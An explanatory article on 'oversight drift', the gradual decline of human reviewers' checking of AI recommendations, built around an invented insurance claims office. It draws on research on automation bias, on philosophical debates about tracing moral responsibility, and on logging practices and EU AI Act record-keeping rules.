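# How organizations can detect drift in human oversight of AI and trace responsibility for it

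## What oversight drift is and why it is hard to blame anyone for it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's output and can approve, correct, override or stop it. Organizations rely on it when software recommends a decision and a person confirms it. Oversight drift is a gradual decline in how well those people check the system, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. It lets errors through, and after a serious error there may be nobody in the organization whose choice explains what happened.

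Suppose a health insurer has 20 claims reviewers. Each month an AI system recommends paying or denying each of 10,000 claims, and a reviewer must accept or override each recommendation before it takes effect. Each reviewer handles about 24 claims per working day. The system is wrong on 2% of claims, or 200 a month. In January the reviewers open every file, compare the recommendation with the policy and the doctor's notes, and spend about ten minutes on each claim. They catch 160 of the 200 errors. But they notice that the system is rarely wrong, and by summer most of them read its summary and open the file only if something looks odd. By December they accept nearly everything, spend under two minutes on each claim, and catch 80 of the 200 errors. The following March the system misreads a policy exclusion and recommends denying a claim for cancer treatment. A reviewer accepts the recommendation,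 and the patient goes without treatment for eleven weeks.

Nobody in the office chose this. The reviewers never agreed to check less, but each skipped a page here and there on claims that looked like hundreds of sound ones before. The manager saw the backlog shrink and had no figure for missed errors. The procedure the director signed in January still requires reviewers to open every file. The monthly changes were also small. If the share of errors caught fell evenly from 80% to 40% over eleven months, each reviewer, who meets about ten errors a month, missed about a third of an error more each month, while chance alone moves a reviewer's monthly count by one or two.

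Review is sometimes fast by design rather than because of drift. ProPublica, the investigative news organization, reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, through a system the company had built for the purpose. Cigna (2023) replied that the account was inaccurate and that its software only matches billing codes and is not AI. A later article, republished by the physicians' group PNHP, described company dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and medical directors who objected that this was too little time to do a good job. Whoever is right about the quality of those reviews, people designed the process and set the four-minute figure, so an investigator has a starting point that the invented office lacks.

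### Oversight, complacency and bias

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), similarly defines oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They add that oversight is deliberate, because an organization has to assign it to someone, train that person and give the job a place in its structure. Oversight can still decline without anyone deciding that it should.

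The EDPS also concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if the organization chart assigns it to a person. By December, the insurer's claims decisions were close to automated in this sense, although it employed 20 people to confirm them.

Psychologists have two terms for what happened to those 20 people. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the other evidence at hand. It produces errors of omission, where a reviewer misses a problem because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, where a reviewer follows bad advice, as with the cancer claim. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).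 Complacency appeared when people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias also affected experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it, so a memo asking everyone to stay alert does little to help.

Neither term implies a change over time. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not need months of habit to show this effect. Showing drift requires following the same people over time.

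Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did this for software. They tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of the AI code's quality, and if the code improved, it made sense to approve more of it and comment less. The change also varied between reviewers, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less so.

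### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the best-known explanation of how a good machine can make its supervisor less capable. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then keeps the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. Failures also require more skill than routine work because they are unusual. The more reliable the machine is, the less practised its supervisor will be when it fails.

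Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge, since people forget what they don't use often. She noted that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, the claims office's January reviewers used to decide claims themselves, but a reviewer who joins in the second year may never have decided one unaided. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

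Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this carries over to AI and that "oversight degrades the overseer". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is more cautious, calling the application to software agents "analogical rather than measured". That caution seems right for part of the argument. Losing fast manual control hardly matters for a claims reviewer, who has the file at hand and does not have to stabilize a reactor, but losing working knowledge plausibly does.

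Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. The claims office shows why. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer reads an average of 50 files for each one that contains an error, which takes a little over eight hours at ten minutes a file. At 0.5%, the reviewer reads 200 files, which takes about 33 hours. Most of that work produces nothing that the reviewer or the manager can see.

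### Drift in attention, in skill and in rules

Drift in attention means that the reviewer could find the error but no longer looks. People often don't notice it in themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several hadn't realized they had stopped checking until an output turned out to be wrong. Others already knew, and one called it a problem of discipline. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of these defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 3.49 on missed defects and 4.14 on caught ones. The study covered a single laboratory session, so it can show that people miss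 their own lapses but not how lapses build up over a year.

A reviewer whose skill has drifted still reads the file but cannot tell that the recommendation is wrong. In the same experiment, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these were groups of only six and seven people. The distinction between lost attention and lost skill affects what a manager does next, because a bad error may bring a reviewer's attention back the same afternoon, but lost knowledge takes practice to rebuild.

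Oversight can also drift through rules or settings, when the office itself changes how much checking it requires. Suppose a team leader lets reviewers accept low-value recommendations ten at a time to clear a holiday backlog, and nobody switches the setting back. In the autumn someone raises the value limit. Each change can be traced to a person, but that person was dealing with a backlog, not deciding how much oversight there should be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people usually start by approving each action, later monitor a stream of actions, and finally receive a summary afterwards. When the machine works in seconds, an approval step looks like a bottleneck, so someone removes it. Some of this is openly planned. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence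 grew. Such a plan is a decision, not drift, if someone writes it down and signs it. It becomes drift when the releases accumulate without anyone comparing the result with the original standard. This is close to what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which repeated departures come to seem normal because nothing bad followed.

All of these concern the overseers. The AI model can also drift, meaning that its accuracy changes over time, for example because the claims it receives no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Gaube and colleagues list model drift among the risks that oversight is meant to catch. Oversight drift and model drift can occur separately or together, and both affect how many errors reach patients.

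| Claims office, 10,000 recommendations a month | AI errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Model worsens, reviewers steady | 400 | 80% | 80 |
| Model steady, reviewers drift | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| Both decline | 400 | 40% | 240 |
| Model improves, reviewers drift | 100 | 40% | 60 |

In the last row, patients are only slightly worse off than in January, so complaints barely rise, yet the office has lost half its capacity to catch mistakes. If the model later gets worse, perhaps after an update, the harm to patients will increase suddenly.

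### Why responsibility is hard to trace

People are often responsible for things they could not control at the moment they happened. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to brake in time. We blame the driver anyway, because hours earlier, when sober, the driver chose to drink and knew that a drive home would follow. Philosophers call it tracing when we explain someone's responsibility for a later lapse by an earlier act or omission they controlled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes such responsibility as derivative, meaning that its conditions are not met at the time of the harm but were met at some suitable earlier time. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe 2018) recounts the dispute over how many cases tracing covers.

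Tracing looks easy with the drunk driver because the case involves one person, one evening and a danger that everybody knows about. It is harder with the reviewer who accepted the cancer denial. The reviewer was inattentive in March but probably unaware of it, so we look further back. In February the reviewer was just as inattentive. The previous August, the reviewer skipped the doctor's notes on a routine claim, a small omission that turned out harmless and resembled what 19 colleagues were doing. Even the first skipped page is too minor to justify blaming the reviewer for a patient's eleven weeks without treatment. The office handled 120,000 recommendations that year, and its failure consists of thousands of similar omissions, none of which stands out as the first wrong.

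Looking further up the hierarchy for someone responsible does not help much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people control an autonomous system only if its outcomes can always be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must have understood the system's behaviour and been able to influence it. The manager had that influence but did not know that checking had weakened, and the director knew even less.

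An insurer that sets up human review and never tests it has been careless, and its director had some reason to expect oversight to weaken. Bainbridge warned of the problem more than forty years ago, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cautions organizations against assuming that human oversight maintains itself. But this carelessness can't be tied to a particular date, and it was equally present in every month when nothing went wrong. The charge against the director would be far more precise if, say, a report had reached them on 3 September showing that reviewers now caught 55% of errors, and they had filed it without acting. That would be a decision point, meaning a dated occasion on which a person with authority and notice of weakening oversight acted or failed to act.

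Several measures might produce such occasions. Organizations can record overrides, acceptances and review times, and monitor the figures statistically. They can plant known errors among real cases, or have outsiders audit how people actually check. They can periodically requalify reviewers and the oversight arrangement itself, rotate operators between tasks, or adopt the practices of organizations such as aircraft carriers that run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Two questions apply to each measure: does it detect the decline, and does it attribute responsibility by leaving a dated decision by an identifiable person? A measure can do one without the other. A monthly chart of catch rates may detect the drift but attribute it to no one if nobody has a duty to read it. A director's annual signature under the words "human review is in place" supplies a name and a date but may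 detect nothing.

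## What a decision point must be for responsibility to be traced to it

After the cancer denial, an investigator might find the director's January signature, a chart of catch rates and a log of the time each reviewer spent on each claim. Whether any of these makes someone responsible for the patient's eleven weeks without treatment depends on what tracing requires. Philosophers who accept tracing agree that it requires an earlier moment when the person had control, but they disagree about how much the person must have been able to foresee then. This matters for oversight drift because people can foresee little on any particular day when the change is gradual.

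### The tracing condition

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* sets two conditions for keeping a system under human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

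Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from the theory of guidance control, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if a strong reason against the action would have stopped it in a wide enough range of circumstances. It is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, knowing that it affects others and that others may react. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they chose to use a random process. The tracing condition comes from this ownership requirement.

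A single person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will be responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition. The claims office could fail in the same way if some reviewers know that they no longer open the files but think the company is responsible for the results, while the director accepts responsibility but believes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors.

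Van den Hoven's example of a pilot adds a time to the condition, which so far identifies only a person. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. A pilot who skips this and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of the earlier omission. If the pilot did nothing wrong but an engineer failed to do their part, the engineer may be responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a director who relies on human review has a duty to find out whether it works, and whoever designs the review software should make that possible.

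### Jeff the Jerk

*The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas 2005) argues that tracing often fails because the person could not have foreseen the outcome. Its best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who has to lay off a group of long-serving employees and does it rudely and without sympathy. By this time Jeff is so insensitive that he lacks the control that responsibility requires, so we look for an earlier decision and find one he made at 15. Jeff noticed that the boys who did well with girls were jerks, worried about whether his friends would laugh at him, and decided to become like those boys. Within a school year he had succeeded. But a 15-year-old could not have foreseen that this would lead him to humiliate people he was laying off.

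We want to hold Jeff responsible, but he had no control when he fired the employees, and he did not foresee the firing earlier, when he did have control. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise our view of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Timpe agrees that tracing is hardest when conduct comes from habit or character rather than deliberation. It is easy to trace responsibility to a student who fails a test after choosing a party over studying, because the student weighed that choice the night before. Oversight drift consists mostly of habit, so responsibility for it is hard to trace.

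Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that Vargas demands too much foresight. They also doubt that Jeff lacks control, since people can control what they do unreflectively and most jerks could behave better, but they grant the point for the sake of argument. They then describe the outcome in three ways:

1. Jeff fires those particular employees on that day in that manner.
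2. Jeff fires some employees at some company despicably because of his jerky character.
3. Jeff treats some people poorly at some point because of his jerky character.

The teenage Jeff could have foreseen only the third, but Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough to hold him responsible. People who choose to get drunk don't know in detail what they will do later, and we hold them responsible anyway. It also doesn't help Jeff if he thought his new manner was cool, because being cool doesn't excuse treating people badly.

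If they are right, the claims director may already have been responsible in January. The director could not have foreseen that a particular reviewer would accept a particular denial the following March, but could have foreseen that some patients would lose treatment because reviewers had come to check less. This harm can be described in general terms, but the description must mention the decline in checking, or it will also cover the ordinary risk of error. Even in January the reviewers missed 40 errors a month, so anyone could have predicted that some patient would be wrongly denied while the office was working as planned.

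Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, objects that being responsible for an outcome under a general description does not make someone responsible for it under a specific one. Jeff might owe anyone he has hurt a general apology for being a jerk, but that is different from owing each employee a personal apology for the cruel way he fired them. Tracing also gets the amount of blame wrong. Jeff's teenage plan was foolish, while the firing was cruel. Blaming him only as much as the plan deserves is too little for the cruelty, but blaming him as much as the cruelty deserves holds him to account for a worse attitude than he had when he made the plan.

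Tiffany reaches this view through Canadian criminal law. Until 2022, a section of the Criminal Code allowed courts to treat the intention to become intoxicated as a substitute for the intention to commit a later assault, even if the attacker was by then acting like an automaton. The Supreme Court struck the section down, and Parliament replaced it with a version that requires the risk to have been objectively foreseeable. Tiffany thinks the new version still attributes to people a state of mind they did not have, and would replace it with an offence of dangerous intoxication, which would treat becoming intoxicated as the wrong and the assault as a harm it caused.

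This division suits organizations well. The wrong is what the director did with the available information, and the patient's lost treatment is its consequence. How serious the wrong was depends on what the director knew that day. Ignoring a report that reviewers catch 78% of errors is a much smaller failing than ignoring a report that they catch 55%, even if the same patient later suffers.

### Greg the Greedy and gradual change

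Fischer and Tognazzini could trace Jeff's conduct to an earlier time because Jeff made a decision. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) describes a case without one. Greg moves to a new school at about 12 and copies the obnoxious manners of the popular pupils without ever deciding to. His classmates reward him for it, and no single incident is serious enough for the school to intervene. He later becomes polished and pleasant, but he can no longer see the interests of people he considers beneath him as a reason to do anything. When his company asks him for a list of jobs to cut, he searches for every job that could go, for the chance of a slightly larger bonus.

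Shabo examines twelve moments at which Greg might have seen where he was heading, from his first imitation of a classmate to his first job. Greg could not have been expected to recognize at any of them the risk that he would one day impose needless hardship on people because he had become indifferent to them. But he knew at each stage that he was being unkind and had reason to stop. Each time he ignored that reason, he became a little less sensitive to the next warning. Shabo concludes that Greg is to blame for the job losses, although we cannot trace the blame to any particular time, and calls this an "untraceable responsibility transmission".

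To support this, Shabo imagines a second Greg with almost the same history. A few people look down on his smugness, he reflects on it, and he keeps just enough sensitivity to be directly blameworthy for his list. Most of us would also blame this second Greg for becoming so callous, though he could not have foreseen it either. Anyone who excuses the first Greg has to explain at what stage the blame stopped accumulating.

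Shabo's tentative compromise requires foresight only if the harm depended on a pivotal time, when a person does something that carries a recognizable risk of leaving them no reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. Drinking without a plan for getting home is an example. If someone secretly spikes a driver's iced tea, drinking it is pivotal too, but the driver could not have known and is not to blame. Greg's life contains no pivotal time. By this definition, even Jeff's decision was not pivotal, because he had years to change course.

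The claims office changed much as Greg did, gradually and without reflection, and it was rewarded with a shrinking backlog. But Greg was one person, and at every stage he had some idea of how he was treating others. In the office, many people contributed to the decline, and the director didn't know about it. Shabo's explanation applies only if someone kept ignoring warning signs, so the office has a reason to produce those signs and send them to the director.

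The report of 3 September would be such a sign. It would not mark a pivotal time in Shabo's sense, since a director who files it can still act in October. A decision point need not be the person's last chance to act, so it requires less than a pivotal time does. If the director files similar reports in October and November, there are three decision points, and the case for blame grows with each.

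### Omissions and negligence

Most failures of oversight are omissions, such as a reviewer not opening a file or a manager not asking how many errors get through. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* gives everyday parallels, such as people who leave a dog in a hot car or forget to pick up something they promised to buy. We blame them, although they seem to have had neither awareness of the omission nor control over it.

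Fischer and Tognazzini trace responsibility for some omissions to earlier omissions. They use an example from the philosopher Angela Smith, who forgot a close friend's birthday. Smith did not choose to forget, but she could have put the date in a calendar or set a reminder. They think that if she had done everything possible and still forgot, the friend would not be justified in blaming her. A director who never arranges to measure missed errors resembles Smith, who didn't record the date. An investigator can trace responsibility to the director's earlier omission, but still has no date for it.

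Murray's *The Place of the Trace* considers a ship's captain who knows her route so well that she slips into a daydream and hits submerged rocks. She seems responsible, but she never chose to daydream or to put the ship at risk. Matt King argued in 2014 that tracing cannot help with such cases. He distinguished recklessness, in which people know they are taking a risk, from negligence, in which they do not. Someone who throws a large rock off a cliff is reckless if they realize it might hit a person below and negligent if that never occurs to them.

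As Murray reconstructs the argument, tracing negligence leads to a regress. Suppose Pete gets drunk without thinking about the risk, drives home and crashes. He has no control at the moment of the crash, so we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. But he was negligent then too, since the danger had not occurred to him, so we have to go back further, and the same problem arises. We could stop the regress by explaining directly why Pete is responsible for the negligent decision to drink. King replies that the same explanation would then work for the crash, so we would not need tracing.

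Murray answers that the two lapses differ. In the bar, Pete was able to think about the drive home but didn't, which Murray calls substandard awareness. At the wheel, he no longer had that ability. An unused ability can therefore explain his responsibility for the lapse in the bar but not for the crash, so we need tracing to connect them. This answer works only if people can be directly responsible for failing to use an ability they have. Murray cites existing accounts of how this is possible but doesn't defend one in the article, and a reader who rejects them all still faces the regress.

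Murray also uses psychological research to explain why careful people are negligent. People have limited attention and divide it among tasks according to how much effort each seems to need, how much it matters and what else they could be doing. The captain may care deeply about the ship but be overconfident because she knows the route. A claims reviewer who has read dozens of files since the last error has a similar reason to think the next one needs little effort.

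In the claims office, Murray's distinction separates lost attention from lost skill. If people can be responsible for not using abilities they have, a reviewer who did not open the file in March is directly responsible for a lapse, though perhaps a minor one, and the investigator does not need to trace responsibility further back. If the reviewer's skill had decayed, the investigator has to look for an earlier time when someone could have maintained it. That person is more likely to be the manager who assigned the work than the reviewer who did it.

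### Accounts that do without tracing

Some philosophers would drop tracing altogether. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) summarizes King as proposing that recklessness or negligence can fully explain why people are responsible in the cases that seem to need tracing. On this view, a drunk driver who knew the danger when ordering the drinks was reckless then, so explaining the driver's responsibility doesn't require transferring it from the drinking to the driving. The proposal is harder to defend for negligence, because King compared negligence with mere inadvertence in a 2009 article and argued that the parallels suggest negligent people are not responsible for the harm they cause.

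On that view, the director is not responsible for what happened in the office before September, because the director never knowingly took the risk of weak checking. If the director reads on 3 September that reviewers catch 55% of errors, understands what that means and does nothing, the director is then taking that risk knowingly. That is recklessness rather than possible negligence, and even a sceptic about negligence can accept recklessness as a basis for responsibility. But the director must have read and understood the report, and a director who never opened it can still be accused only of negligence.

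Fischer and Tognazzini describe another approach, in which Smith uses the forgotten birthday to argue that we are responsible for conduct that reflects our judgments about what matters. Forgetting a friend's birthday suggests that we care less about the friend than we should, whether or not we ever made a choice, so this account does not require us to date a decision. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the forgetting reflects badly on a person only if they failed to take the steps a good friend would take, so responsibility must still be traced to that earlier failure.

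Murray's captain is a harder case for an attitude-based account, because she cares about her ship and passengers. Organizations probably contain many people like her. A director may care about patients and never ask about missed errors because the backlog is falling and few people complain. That silence is weak evidence of the director's values. Filing a report of a 55% detection rate without a question or a note is much stronger evidence, so an attitude-based account also benefits from a decision point.

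In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a form of responsibility that does not depend on fault. AI agents carry out long series of actions with little supervision, so nobody can usefully review each one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that the person who deploys such an agent is answerable for what it does because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If the idea extends to the claims office, the director would owe the patient an answer even if nobody had reported a decline, but would not necessarily deserve blame.

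### Four tests for a decision point

None of these philosophers offers a test for organizations, but combining the requirements of the stricter accounts gives four tests. An event that passes all four should also count under the more lenient accounts.

- **Date:** an investigator can say when the person acted or when the time for acting ran out. This avoids the search through Greg's twelve moments.
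- **Control:** the person had the authority and the means to change how the office checks claims.
- **Notice:** the person knew that checking had weakened, and roughly by how much. General knowledge that people become complacent might satisfy Fischer and Tognazzini, but it leaves room for the objections of Shabo and Tiffany.
- **Connection:** the harm is of the kind that the notice warned about, and a reasonable response would have made it substantially less likely.

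Only one of five events in the claims office passes all four.

| Event | Date | Control | Notice | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director signs the procedure in January | Yes | Yes | No, checking is still sound | Weak, since the procedure requires full checking |
| Reviewer skips the doctor's notes on a routine claim in August | Only if someone recorded it | Over that claim only | No | No |
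| Team leader allows reviewers to accept claims in batches | Yes | Yes, for the team | No | Only if the cancer claim went through in a batch |
| Director files the report of 3 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer accepts the cancer denial in March | Yes | Over that claim only | No | Yes |

The connection test is the hardest to apply, because even good reviewers miss errors. Suppose that reviewers in March still catch 40% of the 200 errors, as they did in December, and miss 120. At January's rate of 80%, they would have missed 40. Restoring the old standard would have caught 80 of the 120 missed errors, so there is about a two in three chance that a reviewer would have caught the mistake in the cancer patient's case. If the director had instead stopped the decline at 55%, reviewers would have missed 90, and the chance would have been one in four. Both estimates assume that this error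 was no harder to spot than the rest. Because the chance depends on how the director would have responded to the report, an investigator must decide what a reasonable director would have done before saying how closely the failure to act is connected to the harm.

People may still be responsible when a decision point fails one of these tests. Shabo would blame people for gradual changes that have no date, and Baum and colleagues would require an answer from people who had no notice. The reviewer who accepted the denial may also be responsible for that single lapse. An event that passes the tests can support a charge about the decline itself, even on a strict view of what responsibility requires.

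### Creating responsibility and revealing it

A measure can create responsibility by giving someone notice and a choice they did not have before. It can also reveal existing responsibility by supplying evidence of what someone did or knew. The September report creates responsibility because the director now knows about the decline and can act on it. A system log showing which team leader switched on batch acceptance, and when, reveals responsibility the team leader already had from making that choice.

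The same data can make someone responsible for acting or only serve as evidence later, depending on when it is seen. If a manager works out in September that reviewers spend three minutes on each claim instead of ten, and tells the director, the director has to decide what to do. If a lawyer works this out from the same records in April, after the harm, it may show that the office was careless for months, but it comes too late for anyone to have acted on it. Responsibility can also arise without evidence. A manager who tells the director in a corridor that reviewers have stopped reading the files has given notice, but if both later deny the conversation, an investigator may never learn of it.

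How much responsibility a measure creates depends on which philosopher is right. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee fairly specifically, or only for risks they knowingly took, there may be little responsibility for the decline until someone is told about it, and a measure that tells them creates most of the responsibility an investigator later finds. For Fischer and Tognazzini, the director was arguably responsible from January, and the response to the September report was a second and more serious failure. Tiffany would treat that response as a separate wrong and judge it by what the director knew and cared about at the time. For Shabo and Smith, people can be responsible before anyone measures anything, so a measure mostly reveals responsibility, although each ignored warning adds to it. Baum and colleagues would find the director answerable in any case, and good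 records would make it easier to give the patient an answer.

Notifying someone of a problem to make them responsible for it is useful only if they have control over it. If an organization tells reviewers that they catch too few errors but leaves them with 24 claims a day and no power to change that workload, it could put them in a "moral crumple zone", where operators take the blame for a failure that the wider system produced.

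Requiring notice also gives people a reason to avoid it. If a director becomes responsible by reading the September report, the director may be safest never commissioning it. Van den Hoven's pilot suggests a remedy, because we can trace responsibility to the pilot's failure to check. The office could require the director to review the detection rate by the third working day of each month and sign for it. A director who skips the review has no notice of the decline and so does not pass all four tests, but has still neglected a known duty on a known date. That charge is more precise than one of being careless all year, and the director can't answer it by saying that nobody told them.

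## Recording overrides, acceptances and the time spent on review

A director who must sign off on the state of human review every month needs figures, and most of them come from log entries. The claims office makes 10,000 decisions a month, so its software can store 120,000 dated records a year, each with the reviewer's name. If the records hold only the name, the date and the word "accepted", nobody can use them to tell a careful decision in January from a careless one in December.

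### One log entry, field by field

Phiri, Priem and colleagues (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, consider a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many organizations could show that the override happened. Far fewer could show what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether the clinician could still intervene at that moment. A fuller entry for the cancer claim, with invented details, might look like this:

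| Field | Entry for the cancer claim | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 48213, cancer treatment | Which patient the decision affected, and which similar claims to re-examine |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since 1 March | Whether the misreading began with an update |
| Recommendation | Deny under exclusion 7(b), confidence 94% | What the system advised, and how strongly |
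| What the reviewer was shown | Summary screen; reviewer did not open the policy or the doctor's notes | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence against the advice |
| Reviewer's prior view | Blank | Whether the reviewer had an opinion before seeing the advice |
| Decision | Reviewer 14 accepted, 9 March, 14:12 | Who decided, and when |
| Reason | "Agree with system" | Almost nothing, since the words fit any claim |
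| Time taken | 95 seconds | That the reviewer did not spend the usual ten minutes on the file |
| Reversible until | 18:00, when the denial letter went out | Whether anyone could still have stopped the denial |

Nobody can reconstruct some of these facts later unless the software captured them at the moment of decision. Priem makes this point about what the clinician saw and whether intervention was still possible. If an investigator reopens the cancer claim in April, the screen will show the file as it stands then, perhaps with the patient's appeal already in it. The software therefore has to save the screen's contents, or at least the version of each document, when the reviewer decides. It should also record which documents were available and which of them the reviewer opened.

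The reversibility field helps show who had control over the outcome. If the denial letter goes out as soon as a reviewer clicks, nobody else can prevent the harm. If letters wait until six o'clock, a supervisor has almost four hours to stop this one, and it is reasonable to ask what the supervisor did in that time.

The prior view takes the most work to record, because the reviewer has to decide before seeing the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, and note that it also leaves an audit trail. An office could ask for it on a sample, for example by having the software hide the recommendation on a random one in 20 claims until the reviewer has entered a decision. That would be 500 claims a month, or 25 per reviewer, and would take each reviewer about four hours. The AI should be wrong about as often on these claims as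 on the rest. If reviewers disagree with it on 1.6% of the sampled claims but override it on only 0.8% of the rest, they are probably checking the rest less well, although people who decide unaided may also make more mistakes. One month would bring only about eight disagreements, so the office would need to combine half a year of results before trusting the difference.

The reason field is the easiest to fake. Shiraki, another participant in the Commission website's discussion, calls a rationale that records only the conclusion "a label". If the software offers "agree with system" as a default, the office will collect thousands of identical reasons a month, and a recorded approval will look like a review even when there was none. Requiring free text doesn't solve this, because a reviewer can paste the same sentence each time or have an AI assistant write a new one. It is better to ask for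 something the reviewer can find only in the file, such as the date the doctor requested the treatment, which a supervisor can check in seconds. A correct answer still proves only that the reviewer opened the right page, but the reviewer of the cancer claim didn't open it.

The office also has to stop people from editing old entries. If a manager can rewrite a March entry in April, that entry is poor evidence of what happened in March. Any correction should be a new entry with its own date and author.

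### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems but leaves most of these fields to the organization. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, observes that the law gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. The law does not require a claims reviewer's name, reading time or reasons.

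The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a high-risk system to reach its users in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reverse its output and stop it. These provisions concern what overseers are able to do, so the claims office's software could have an excellent override button in December even though reviewers are missing 120 errors a month by then.

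*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the logs it generates for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Insurers and banks keep these logs among the records that financial services law already requires. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for the companies that supply the systems. If reviewers work in separate claims software, the record of their clicks may not count as a log that the AI system generated, and these provisions would then not cover it.

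If the claims office deletes its logs after six months, they will not cover the whole of a decline that takes a year. An investigator who arrives on 1 April will find nothing older than October, when reviewers were already catching fewer than half of the errors. The investigator could not compare March's reviews with the careful ones from January of the previous year, or check the data behind the report of 3 September. An office that wants to detect oversight drift has to keep at least a sample of entries from the time when checking was known to be sound.

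*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. It would look instead for a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The trigger is the most useful of these for tracing responsibility. If the office writes down that a named manager must investigate when average review time falls below six minutes, that manager's duty begins on the day it does.

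These EU duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Even then, the duties might not cover the claims office, because for health insurance Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing, not claims handling.

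Much earlier, in 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that told banks to track overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and analyze how the overridden cases turned out. Under the guidance, a high override rate was a sign that the model might need revision. The claims office worries about the opposite, a rate that falls towards zero, which a bank could easily have taken as a sign that the model was working well.

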